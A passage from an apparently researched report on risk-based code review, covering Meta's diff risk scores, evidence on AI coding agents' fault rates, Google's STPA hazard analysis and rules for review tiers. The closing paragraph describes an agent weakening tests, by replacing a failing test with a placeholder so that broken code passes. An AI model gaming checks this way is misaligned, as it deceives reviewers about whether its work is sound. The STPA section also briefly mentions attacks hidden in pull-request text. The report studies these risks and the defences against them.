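| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, trained on risk | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, without training on risk | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
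| iDiffLlama-13B, trained on risk | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The best model was less than half the size of iCodeLlama-34B, but it had also been trained on Meta's past diffs, which show how code changes, and not just on finished code. Before it was trained on risk, the same model did worse than the regression, so general knowledge of programming was not enough. After that training, it also worked in a second part of Meta whose code it had not been trained on. There it caught 39.4% of 160 SEVs at the 10% setting, while the regression used there caught 26.3%.

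Meta has since found other uses for the score. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) lists 19, including choosing tests and reviewers, and reports that engineers landed more than 10,000 changes during a sensitive period in 2024 when a freeze would previously have stopped them. The score covers only code. Meta has built separate models for configuration changes, another large cause of its incidents, but these were at an earlier stage in 2025. A company with only a code model would have had no score for changes like the CrowdStrike rule file.

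### Most flagged changes are harmless

In a newer example from Adams and colleagues (2026), the score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of the diffs that cause incidents. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 diffs cause an incident.

| | Cause an incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 9,994 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 89,996 | 90,000 |

About 1 in 1,667 flagged diffs causes an incident, compared with 1 in 22,500 of the others. A flagged diff is therefore 13.5 times as risky, but still 99.94% likely to be harmless. If each review takes 15 minutes, reading all the flagged diffs takes 2,500 hours, or about 417 hours for each harmful one. Reading diffs at random would take 2,500 hours for each harmful one. The score saves a lot of time, but a reviewer could easily read flagged diffs for months without seeing a harmful one, and might stop taking the flags seriously.

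The 13.5 ratio does not depend on how common incidents are, but the share of false alarms does. At the 0.17% rate in the 2023 test set, the same score would flag 102 harmful diffs among 10,000, or about 1 in 98.

Results from different companies are also hard to compare because harmful changes are more common at some than at others. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a model at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, where about 5% of commits have caused incidents. On data the model had not seen, 92.6% of the commits it flagged were harmful, and it caught 78.8% of all harmful ones. If 5% of those test commits were harmful, the model wrongly flagged only about 0.33% of the safe ones. At a company with 10 incidents in 100,000 changes, the same error rates would produce about 330 false alarms and 8 correct flags, so only about 2% of flags would be right.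 Prime Video had not yet tried the model during a live event.

In the Prime Video study, counts of added and deleted lines also made predictions worse. The amount of code involved improved Meta's diff model, however, so a company should probably test change size on its own data before building a rule around it.

### What the score measures

A Diff Risk Score is roughly the chance that a change is faulty multiplied by the chance that the fault becomes an incident. The second factor partly reflects severity. At Meta, a fault counts as an incident (a SEV) if, for example, it breaks a product's core functions with no workaround, or causes an important problem with privacy, security or billing. A fault in a critical service is more likely to qualify, and the regression's features include whether a file belongs to such a service. But all faults that qualify get the same label, whether they cause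 a brief outage or a permanent loss of data.

Consider three changes, with invented probabilities:

| Change | Chance of a fault | Chance that a fault becomes an incident | Score | Worst credible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New search for the help pages | 2% | 1% | 0.02% | Customers can't find help for an afternoon |
| New time limit for payments | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | A few hours of lost sales |
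| New clean-up job for customer accounts | 0.02% | 100% | 0.02% | Every customer's records |

The help search and the clean-up job have the same score, and anyone using only the score would send the payment change to a reviewer before either of them.

A company could try to fix this by training a model on only its worst incidents, but it would have very few examples. Even a long record without a disaster is weak evidence that disasters are very rare. If none of 855,282 changes has caused one, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3 in 855,282, or 1 in 285,000. At 30,000 changes a day, that would allow a disaster roughly every 10 days. The true rate is surely far lower at any company still in business, but the company would need evidence other than its incident labels to show that.

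The labels also depend on the precautions in use at the time. Suppose 100 changes to a login system and 20 to a reporting tool contain serious faults. Careful reviewers catch 90 of the login faults, while reviewers of the reporting tool catch 10. Each system then has 10 incidents, and if they have the same number of changes, a model trained only on incidents will rate them equally risky. If the company stopped reviewing both, login would have 100 incidents and reporting 20. This matters when a company uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review, as Meta now does in RADAR, because a low score may partly reflect the review being removed.

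In Meta's diff model, changes with more reviewers and better-tested files were more likely to cause incidents. Mockus and colleagues think this is because engineers recognise dangerous work and check it more carefully, but some faults still get through. The model has no measure of the engineers' suspicion, so it associates the extra checking with the danger. The team chose other predictors for production, partly because it could not give engineers a tool that seemed to recommend fewer reviews.

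Experimental evidence shows that a high risk score can change how people review. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on 15,794 diffs in the riskiest 5%. Half had an extra recommended reviewer and a warning, which diff authors could bypass. These diffs received 6% more comments, and authors abandoned them 13% more often, while the time from publication to landing rose by less than 0.5%. The share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by about 10%, but authors may sometimes have lowered the score without making the change safer. The trial did not count incidents.

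Authors could also clear the warning by adding a plan for a safe rollback. That is a sensible precaution, but it only makes a fault easier to undo, not less likely. A company that records only whether the warning was cleared can't tell whether someone checked the code or just planned how to roll it back.

### Are agents' changes more likely to be faulty?

Nearly all the evidence on agents comes from open-source projects and concerns bugs, reverts or later fixes, which are much more common than incidents and usually less harmful. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) measured how often merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. An AI judge and human annotators checked whether each later change corrected the earlier one. Over the same period, 3.68% of agents' pull requests needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds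 of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

The difference may partly reflect lighter review. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. Their own data ends in July 2025, so the result also comes from agents much weaker than those now in use.

In contrast, *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted commits by Claude Code 32% less often than human commits. Commits by three agents also came immediately before a bug fix to the same file less often than their share of all commits would predict. But these agents did a disproportionate amount of maintenance and bug fixing, so the results may reflect their tasks as much as their skill.

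Merging is a poor test of whether an agent's code is sound. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran an automatic quality checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. Most of the problems the fixes introduced concerned maintainability. Bugs were less common, but the checker often rated them severe. Such a tool's severity ratings do not measure how much harm a problem would do to users.

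It is not clear that an agent's change is more likely to be faulty than a person's when the task and the amount of review are the same.

### Would a model trained on people's changes still work?

Even if agents made as many mistakes as people, a model could misjudge agents because its features mean something different for them. Meta's regression counts how many diffs the author has landed. An agent that has landed 100,000 would look like the most experienced engineer in the company, although it may remember none of them. The diff model considers how long a change took because one that takes a person three weeks is probably difficult, but an agent might finish the same work in an hour.

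Code changes by AI agents can be smaller or larger than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 agent pull requests with 6,135 human ones and found that the agents' were smaller. For infrastructure code, which sets up servers and networks, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports a median of 71 lines for people and 247 to 302 for agents. Agents also differ from each other. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests by the agent Devin contain more commits on average than people's, while those by OpenAI's Codex contain fewer.

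Some features may remain useful within a single project. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that an agent's pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, after adjusting for the number of files. Across all projects, the number of commits hardly differed between pull requests that needed a fix and those that didn't. The researchers suggest that the code itself may be more informative, and cite a model that uses the code to predict whether anyone will modify an agent's change after merging. Given one change that was later modified and one that wasn't, the model ranks them correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

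Companies would have to retrain these models even without agents, since the causes of faults change over time. Agents make retraining more urgent, because a new version of an agent can alter how thousands of changes look within a week, while reliable labels for those changes may take months. In the meantime, a company could score agents' changes separately and check how often changes at each score cause incidents. If agents' changes with a score of 0.1% cause incidents 0.3% of the time, the model is underestimating their risk.

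### Where AI authorship belongs

An individual change should not get a higher consequence rating because an AI wrote it. A line that deletes the customer table does the same damage whether a person or an agent wrote it. But an agent can make the same mistake in many places. If it adds the same faulty retry rule to 400 services in one afternoon, each pull request affects one service, but all 400 may fail together when traffic rises. The company should judge the reach of the whole batch, as it would if one engineer had made the edits with a script.

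Authorship can reasonably count towards likelihood, as one weak feature among many. The useful details are which agent and version wrote the change, what kind of task it was, and whether a person read the result. Often there is no record that an agent was involved at all. In the infrastructure study, agent involvement was undisclosed in 27,842 of the 38,621 agent pull requests (72%), so a model trained on declared authorship would have counted all of those as human.

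The label also becomes less useful as agents write more of the code. Suppose agents write 80% of a company's changes, and the fault rates are those Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured, 3.68% for agent changes and 2.34% for human ones. Sending every agent change for extra review would cover about 86% of the faulty changes, only slightly more than the 80% expected from reviewing the same number chosen at random.

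## Can ordinary software have a hazard analysis of its own?

A company can learn little from its incident records about losses it has never had. Aviation and medicine use hazard analysis to identify such losses, and a software company could do the same. According to *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025), Google began using a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on its own software in 2020.

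Nancy Leveson developed STPA from her view that safety is a property of the whole system. Engineers who use it start by looking for commands that would cause harm in certain situations, rather than for parts that might break. They also look for wrong or missing information that could lead a person or program to give those commands. Google's reliability engineers write in their USENIX article that they wanted such a method because their long-standing practice of allowing each service a small amount of failure works for slow pages but not for lost data or privacy breaches, where the acceptable amount is zero.

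### How STPA works

Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, teach the method with a familiar decision: whether to roll back a new release. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses that the company can't accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. The losses in this example are revenue, trust in the brand, legal compliance, and injury or death. One of the hazards is a service that delivers data to people who shouldn't see it.
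2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and programs control which others. Here an engineer controls the service by rolling it back, and receives feedback such as error counts and customer complaints.
3. For each control action, work out when it would lead to a hazard.
4. For each of these unsafe control actions, work out how it could come about. The answers are called loss scenarios.

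A control action can be unsafe in only four ways, so engineers can check each one in turn.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example for a rollback |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action when the system needs it | The new version is corrupting data, and the engineer leaves it running |
| Someone takes the action when it causes harm | The engineer restores a version that has a security hole |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer rolls back long after the errors began |
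| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The engineer stops the rollback while some servers still run the faulty version |

Suppose the new version is harming customers and the service keeps running it. In step 4, engineers consider four explanations:

- The engineer sees the errors but makes the wrong decision, perhaps blaming them on unusual traffic.
- The feedback is wrong or missing, for example because the monitoring covers internal servers but not the pages customers see.
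- The engineer orders a rollback, but a freeze on all changes stops the order from reaching the service.
- The order arrives, but the old version can't start because it needs a database version that no longer exists.

In another of Thomas and colleagues' scenarios, someone repairs the service by hand during an emergency. A safeguard in the release system then blocks the rollback because it would overwrite a version the system doesn't recognise. A team that rates a change as easy to undo is assuming that none of these scenarios will happen.

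Each scenario is linked to an unsafe action, the action to a hazard, and the hazard to a loss. If a scenario depends on a piece of code, a reviewer can follow those links to find what harm a fault in that code could do. Dependency graphs and risk scores don't contain that information.

### The quota outage of 2021

Google gives many of its internal services a quota, which limits how much computing power they can use. A program called the quota rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its limit. This saves money, but a service whose quota falls below its needs will run short of resources. Reducing the quota that far is therefore an unsafe control action, of the type in which a controller takes a harmful action.

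Google's engineers looked for ways this could happen. The rightsizer could make a bad decision from correct figures, or receive wrong figures about how much a service was using. Its command might never reach the quota system, or the quota system might mishandle it.

The usage figures looked like the weakest point. Several programs collected the data, and complicated logic combined it. Developers had focused on how the rightsizer adjusted quotas and understood much less about the figures it received.

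In 2021, the rightsizer received usage figures that were far too low for a critical service. Suppose the service needed 1,000 servers but the figures showed it using 300. The rightsizer, working as designed, would then cut the quota to about 300.

The rightsizer delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene if the new quota was wrong, but nobody received a notice that the cut was coming. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, which seems to describe the same outage, gives the delay as 30 days. There were signs of the coming cut, but no engineer was monitoring them. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

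A reviewer could have read every change to the rightsizer without finding the problem. The code that needed attention was the code that calculated usage, which its developers may have thought of as reporting rather than as part of a system that could take a critical service offline. A dependency graph might have shown that the rightsizer used those figures, but not that underestimating usage was much more dangerous than overestimating it, which would only have wasted some computing power.

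Google's engineers do not make clear whether they analysed the rightsizer before or after the outage. If they did so afterwards, knowing what had gone wrong would have made it much easier to ask the right question.

### A flaw in an approved design

A second Google case is better evidence of foresight, because the engineers had not yet built the system, which was supposed to keep road closures on Google Maps up to date. Another organisation would regularly send a file listing every current closure. A program would compare each file with the previous one and send only the differences to the map.

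Klein and colleagues show how a closure could go missing:

1. A new file adds a closure on 25th Street.
2. The program tries to add it to the map, but the request fails.
3. The next file also lists 25th Street, so the program finds no difference and does nothing.
4. The closure never appears, and Google Maps keeps sending drivers down a closed street.

The program assumed that the previous file matched the map. Every component would have worked as designed, and reviewers had already approved the design.

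In the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein recalls that the team found about three flaws in its first 90-minute session. Five engineers spent about 27 hours in total (26 according to Thomas and colleagues) and found seven flaws, or roughly one for every four hours of work. That time included fixing the flaws, which was quick because the team only had to rewrite a design document.

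### How good is the evidence?

Google has used the method on much more than road closures. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026) note in *STPA for Software Workshop* that Barroso has spent five years applying STPA, and a related method for investigating incidents, to dozens of critical internal systems. The USENIX article reports that analyses of some of Google's most complex systems took engineer-weeks each and found hundreds of scenarios in total. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026) devote a chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* to this approach.

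The effort is manageable partly because the diagrams are small. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, while the company's older data-flow diagrams may have more than 100, and engineers can find it hard to know where to start on them. In one analysis, a four-box diagram was enough to show that a controller lacked information it needed to make decisions.

Holthaus also claims that STPA narrows the search for problems from millions of lines of code to a few hundred, because the scenarios point to the code that makes unsafe decisions. But Holthaus presents this as a message that helped persuade colleagues, and gives no measurements to support it.

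Nearly all these reports come from people who teach or promote STPA at Google, and they naturally choose their best examples. Some of the benefits are also hard to verify, since nobody can be sure that an outage would have happened without the analysis. Thomas and colleagues offer stronger evidence. They report that analysts using STPA have several times identified flaws that led to major outages weeks later. The predictions were correct, though the flaws evidently weren't fixed in time.

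Google does not appear to have published a controlled comparison of STPA with ordinary design review. In a useful one, two groups of engineers would spend the same amount of time on similar designs, one using STPA and the other doing an ordinary design review, and researchers would count the serious flaws each group found.

In the nearest experiment, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, asked 21 students to analyse three safety-critical systems, which were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students compared STPA with two older methods. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident and work back through the combinations of events that could cause it. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they take each part and consider what would happen if it failed.

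| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of requirement types found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but took the longest. Per minute, it found only about 10% more requirements than FMEA and 45% more than fault tree analysis. The first column adds up to 100%, so it seems to show each method's share of the students' combined list, not how many of the real dangers each method caught. Each average comes from only three group sessions.

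### Why it has been hard to spread

Google's experience suggests that an ordinary company would struggle to adopt STPA without expert help. Google began training in 2021 with a class of 40. Examples such as the loss of a Mars lander interested the engineers but did not convince them that the method applied to software.

Teaching engineers to draw a useful control structure in two days was very difficult, because they have to decide how much detail to leave out. The instructors also had to learn about seven unrelated systems, one for each person in the first class on control structures. A later three-day workshop filled up within days, but only about half of the people registered came, and most who came never tried the method on their own system. Google has since started building recorded lessons with homework, so that engineers can begin an analysis as they learn.

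Some teams have trouble before they draw anything. In the podcast, Snover says that people often go silent when asked what a system is supposed to achieve. A team that can't state the system's goals will also find it hard to list its losses.

Even experienced teams at Google rarely finish an STPA. Klein estimates that they do about 20% of one, usually stopping because they have already found plenty to fix. They then choose what to fix mainly by how much effort it would take to prevent each scenario and how many ways it could happen, and they avoid estimating probabilities. This is a reasonable way to improve a design, but it doesn't give every component a criticality class. If the team stopped at 20%, a component that appears in no scenario may be one that nobody examined.

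The Linux kernel has been harder to analyze. ELISA, a Linux Foundation project for using Linux in safety-critical products, tried to apply STPA inside it. According to Paoloni's *Safety Architecture Working Group update* (2024), the kernel has no documented control hierarchy and supports thousands of functions, so the group had to change the method heavily and eventually chose a form of FMEA instead. ELISA's *A Systematic Approach to Using the Linux Kernel in a Safety Scenario* (2023) notes that a top-down analysis can miss safety problems deep inside the kernel's subsystems if engineers simplify too early.

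An old company codebase may be more like the kernel than like Google's road closure design. STPA probably works best for a service with a clear purpose and people who understand it. A date-formatting library has no purpose of its own from which engineers could derive losses, so they would have to analyse the services that use it.

### Can language models do the work?

STPA produces a lot of text. A system with 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions, four for each action, and 320 loss scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) notes that developers of software with machine-learning components seldom look for hazards in advance, and proposes using language models to help.

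*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook. People supplied the losses, hazards and control structure, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) as correct and useful.

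The second result is less impressive than it looks. The prompt included hazards from other systems in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those, such as a satellite that could not collect scientific data. The annotators rated all 22 as correct and useful, so only 27 scenarios were both useful and about the aircraft's own hazards. Some of the aircraft scenarios nearly restated the hazard, such as a wing failure that damages the aircraft's structure. The test also did not measure how many important scenarios the model missed, and the handbook may have been in the model's training data.

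*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool meant to prevent omissions. The tool creates four slots for every control action of every controller, one for each type of unsafe action. The model must fill each slot or explain why that type does not apply. But the model also draws the control structure, so if it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no slots for that controller.

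The choice of model made a large difference. Across an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone landing system, the average number of unsafe control actions per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. No safety experts scored the results, so it's impossible to tell whether the longer list is more complete or contains more padding.

Tetteh and colleagues also used their tool to analyse an AI assistant that reviews pull requests. Their description of the assistant did not mention attacks hidden in the text of a pull request, but the tool's analysis still included a requirement to treat every outside pull request as untrusted data. This is a sensible precaution for any company that uses one AI system to review another's code. However, the study's main measure was a keyword search, which tended to give longer analyses higher scores.

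Language models could save much of the time engineers spend on steps 3 and 4, and current models would probably do better than GPT-4o. They may help less with step 1. A model can suggest that an online shop should avoid losing customer records, but it would miss a promise that the sales director made to one large customer.

### From scenarios to files

Before a review system can use even a good STPA to pick out the pull requests that need attention, someone has to turn the scenarios into a list of files or functions and keep it current. In the quota case, the list would include the code that combines usage figures and the code that should warn people about a pending cut. If a coding agent later moved the usage calculation into a new library, the list would point to the wrong file. An automatic check could detect that a listed file had disappeared, but probably not that someone had copied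 the dangerous logic elsewhere.

No company appears to have published a list of this kind for ordinary software, but some projects have built parts of one. *Diving into the Kernel* (Paoloni, Carminati and Papini) describes how ELISA treated each Linux kernel subsystem as a controller, using the subsystem boundaries in the MAINTAINERS file, which records who looks after which code. A tool then traced function calls between subsystems to find possible control actions. This connected a hazard analysis to code ownership, but ELISA later took its kernel work in another direction.

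Raeisdanaei and colleagues store losses, hazards and scenarios as Python objects in the same repository as the program. In one of their examples, each software component must name at least one safety responsibility from the analysis, or the program stops with an error. Tetteh and colleagues keep a machine-readable map from each of their tool's safety principles to the file and function that enforce it. A company could extend either idea to automatically show, in each pull request, the losses linked to the changed code. Neither study tested whether that would improve review.

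### A one-page list of losses

Doing only the first step of STPA would take much less work. Thomas and colleagues' four losses and four hazards would fit on one page. The online shop might write down that it must never charge customers the wrong amount, show one customer's details to another, permanently lose its order records or publish false accounts. Its lawyers, finance staff and engineers could probably agree on a first version in an afternoon.

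Applying STPA everywhere would take far more work. If a company had 500 services and each analysis took three engineer-weeks, the total would be 1,500 engineer-weeks, or about 30 engineers working for a year. By comparison, a three-hour meeting of six people takes 18 person-hours.

| | One-page list of losses | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| What people learn | Which outcomes matter most | How a particular system could cause them |
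| Main weakness | It leaves out components that look harmless | It covers only the systems that someone has analysed |
| When to update it | When the business takes on new duties or products | Also when the system's design changes |

The list would help a reviewer recognise the danger in a change to payments or data deletion. It would not have helped much with Google's usage figures, because nothing in it would have connected them to an outage. A company could reasonably write the list first and save STPA for the few systems that could cause the worst losses. The work would not be wasted, since every STPA needs such a list.

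Losses need careful wording. In Thomas and colleagues' example, all four hazards could damage trust in the brand, even a service that responds too slowly. If a reviewer asked only whether a change could affect trust, almost any visible fault would qualify. "We charge more than 100 customers the wrong amount" covers less than "we lose our customers' trust", but a reviewer can check a pull request against it much more easily.

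## How could review tiers be derived from dependencies and ownership?

A review tier is the amount and kind of review that a policy requires for a change. To assign tiers automatically, a company needs a rule that combines what it knows about severity, reach and reversibility. Researchers and companies proposed several such rules in 2026, but most exist only as designs or small trials.

### Rules that others have proposed

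The most detailed rules come from Hartwig Grabowski, a researcher at Hochschule Offenburg in Germany. Grabowski (2026), in *The Spec Growth Engine*, argues that people should approve changes that affect much of a system and are hard to undo, while agents can make local, reversible changes alone. Each component has a written specification, which includes a contract stating what the component promises to the rest of the system. A program compares the old and new specifications and assigns the strictest gate that any part of the change requires. *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) gives the exact rules, of which these are the main ones:

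| Gate | Changes it covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| HARD | Altering or removing a promise that another component relies on; deleting a component that others rely on; adding a major new part of the system | Normally, a person must accept the change |
| SOFT | Adding a small component; adding a promise without altering the old ones; breaking a promise that nothing relies on yet | The agent may proceed, and a person can look afterwards |
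| AUTO | Declaring a new dependency | Automatic checks decide |

These rules have two gaps. They grade changes to specifications, so a code edit that breaks a specified promise without changing the specification triggers no gate, and only tests can catch it. The rules also don't measure reversibility. Grabowski treats a component's internal changes as reversible, but an internal clean-up job can permanently delete customer records. Grabowski has tried the system only on small tasks, such as building a number-guessing game, and has not measured whether the gates prevent incidents.

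GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* describes a design in which an AI agent scores each merge request (GitLab's term for a pull request) using signals such as the number of services it affects, past incidents in that area, test coverage and the author's history with the files. Some subjects also set a minimum risk level. Changes involving login code, database migrations, personal data or infrastructure are at least High, and those involving cryptography or payments are Critical. The score mixes likelihood with consequence, so a dangerous change could get a low risk score because its author is experienced and the area has had no incidents. The minimum prevents this for payments, but only if the agent recognises that the change involves payments.

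GitLab intends the level only to inform reviewers at first, and no approval depends on it. As of August 2026, nothing produced an assessment yet, according to *duo_mr_risk_classification*, GitLab's page for tracking the feature's release.

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that future systems assess likelihood and consequence separately. One AI agent would estimate how likely a change is to cause a bug, using the files' past defects and how often people edit them. Another would trace which modules the change affects and how central the edited code is. A small edit to a default time limit might have a low bug score but a high impact rating, because many modules depend on that limit. The reviewer would see both reports. The paper sets no fixed tiers and reports no test results.

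JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) applies similar reasoning within a single change, so that reviewers can concentrate on its riskiest parts. The study behind it, *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), describes a prototype that rates files and lines, and an AI judge that marks possible problems red, yellow or green. The prototype also divides the change into chunks, the smallest groups of edits that work on their own. The researchers showed an animated demonstration to 43 practitioners, and 63% expected the tool to take less effort than their current ones. This suggests that reviewers like the idea, but none of them used the prototype to review a real change.

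None of these designs starts from what owners know about the consequences of a failure, although a GitLab project could record some of that knowledge by setting minimum levels for its own files.

### A procedure for the online shop

A simple procedure could combine owners' knowledge with the dependency graph:

1. The owners of each component label it low, medium or high, according to the worst loss on the company's list that it could directly cause.
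2. A program gives each component the highest label among itself and all the components it can reach.
3. A pull request takes the highest resulting tier among the components it edits. In the low tier, it needs only automated checks. In the medium tier, a person also reads it. In the high tier, the readers must include an owner of the most severely affected component.
4. If the change adds or alters something that nobody can undo, such as deleting records or sending messages to customers, it moves up one tier.
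5. If a file has no owner or is missing from the graph, a person must classify it before the change can merge.

The fifth step follows the same reasoning as *AIRA* (2026), a checklist for auditing AI-generated code, which warns that an unknown result does not mean the code is safe. Similarly, Adams and colleagues report that Meta's RADAR falls back to ordinary human review when a change fails any of its checks.

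Suppose the shop's owners label checkout and payments high. They label invoices, emails and reports medium, and everything else low.

| Module | Owner's label | Highest label among the modules it reaches | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| dates | Low | High (payments, checkout) | High |
| invoices | Medium | High (payments, checkout) | High |
| payments | High | High (checkout) | High |
| checkout | High | None | High |
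| emails | Medium | Low (campaigns) | Medium |
| reports | Medium | Low (dashboard) | Medium |
| campaigns | Low | None | Low |
| dashboard | Low | None | Low |

Four of the eight modules end up in the top tier, although the owners labelled only two of them high. Suppose a coding agent submits three changes.

The first change corrects how `dates` rounds the time between two dates to whole days. It goes to the top tier because `dates` can reach `payments`, even though the owner of `dates` might consider the change trivial. The program can also show the reviewer the path from `dates` through `invoices` to `payments`. Someone from the billing team then has a chance to notice that some customers would start paying late fees a day earlier.

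The second change puts new text in a marketing email in campaigns. Campaigns is in the low tier, but nobody can recall an email after customers have received it, so the fourth step moves the change to the medium tier. A person then reads the text and might notice, for example, that it offers 90% off instead of 9%.

The third changes a time limit in a configuration file that payments reads while running. The file is not in the import graph, so a rule based only on reach might let the change through without human review. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) sensibly advises teams to "tier by risk, not by author", but gives a configuration change as an example of one that needs only an automatic check and a glance. The outages at CrowdStrike and Google suggest that this is too lenient for configuration in general. Under the fifth step, a person finds that payments reads the file, adds the link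 to the graph and sends the change to the top tier.

Adding the link lets the next edit to that file get its tier automatically. If 5% of 30,000 daily changes touched unmapped files, investigating each one from scratch would mean 1,500 investigations a day.

### Why the top tier fills up

The main defect of the highest-label rule is that it can put almost every module in the top tier. In the shop, the owner of reports might reasonably decide that publishing false accounts is one of the worst possible losses and raise the module's label to high. The owner of emails might do the same because a fault could show one customer's details to another. Six of the eight modules would then be in the top tier, and only campaigns and dashboard would be below it.

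The problem is worse in a large, densely connected codebase. In the early version of Mozilla with 561 interdependent files, a high label on any of the 1,009 files this group could reach would put all 561 in the top tier. If half of 30,000 daily changes were in that tier, spending 15 minutes reading each one would take about 470 full-time reviewers.

In *Assay*, Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026) measured something similar on five open-source projects. Their tool uses the number and share of modules that a change reaches, and the highest risk score among them. Half of a module's score depends on how many commits it had in the past 90 days, up to 20, and half on how many modules depend on it, up to 10. For example, a module with 10 commits and five dependents scores 0.5 out of 1.

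Level 0 requires tests to pass on the changed modules, and level 1 requires them to pass on everything the change reaches. Level 2 adds a code-style check, a search for exposed passwords and keys, and a critical review. Level 3 also requires a person's approval.

| Project | Modules | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Share at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gin | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 57% |
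| Axum | 90 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 27% |
| Flask | 16 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19% |
| FastAPI | 195 | 149 | 38 | 0 | 8 | 4% |
| Express | 35 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The share of modules at the top level varied greatly by project. Only one of the 343 modules was at level 2, so the intermediate level did little to spread out the work. In Axum, for example, the typical module reached about 1% of the project, but roughly a tenth of the modules reached more than 90%.

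The table counts modules, not changes, so it may understate how much review the rule would require. FastAPI's core package is one of 195 modules, but it had 38 commits in 90 days, more than any other module. Changes to it need a person's approval because they reach 177 modules.

Most of FastAPI's modules are documentation examples, which could cause little harm directly. Owners could label them low, and they would then have no effect under the highest-label rule. But the web services built with FastAPI that could do serious harm are in other organisations' repositories. Grabowski's system lets people mark a component with outside users like these as protected, so that any breaking change to its contract is HARD even if nothing in the graph depends on it.

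Tiwari and colleagues did not test whether their levels matched the harm that changes caused. Their risk score treats frequent edits as a warning sign, while the prototype in the JetBrains study treats rarely edited files and lines as riskier. Both could be right, since frequent edits may introduce more bugs and few people remember how old code works. A company should check both signals against its own incidents before relying on either.

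### Ways to shrink the top tier

One remedy is to reduce a label's influence with each dependency step. Suppose a high label counts as 4, a medium label as 2 and a low label as 1, and each step halves the value. Payments and checkout stay at 4. Invoices gets 2 because it is one step from payments, and dates gets 1. The top tier shrinks from four modules to two, but the date-rounding fix falls to the lowest tier.

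The Google study offers some support for this approach, since every breakage it could trace with certainty was within about 10 steps of the change. But harm doesn't necessarily decrease with distance. If neither invoices nor payments checks the due date, a wrong date will have the same effect on the customer's bill however many modules it passes through. Nobody appears to have published a test of distance-weighted labels against real incidents.

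A second remedy is to require tests at the boundaries between components. If tests show that payments rejects invoices with missing dates or negative totals, those faults in invoices are less likely to cause a wrong payment. The company could then stop extending the high label past that boundary, and invoices and dates would drop to medium. A program could help find boundaries that lack tests. *TDAD* (2026), for example, describes a tool that maps which tests cover which code and gives a coding agent a list of the tests its change affects.

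Boundary tests catch only the faults that someone thought to test for. A due date that is one day early is still a valid date, so payments would accept it. In Grabowski's number-guessing trial, the first version of the game passed 43 tests, but an AI reviewer that compared it with the written goal found three gaps. For example, the game was not supposed to use the network, but no test would have failed if it had.

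Routine tests can also miss slow or unusual effects. Buenahora (2026), in *A practical guide to risk-based code review*, describes a library upgrade at the software company Tealium that halved performance. The team discovered this only through week-long load tests, and then undid the upgrade.

An agent may also weaken the tests. Tiwari and colleagues' tool blocks a merge if fewer tests ran than before, unless a person approves. In a scripted trial, this check stopped a change that broke the code and replaced the failing test with a placeholder. It would miss a change that replaced every deleted test with an empty one, because the number of tests run would stay the same.

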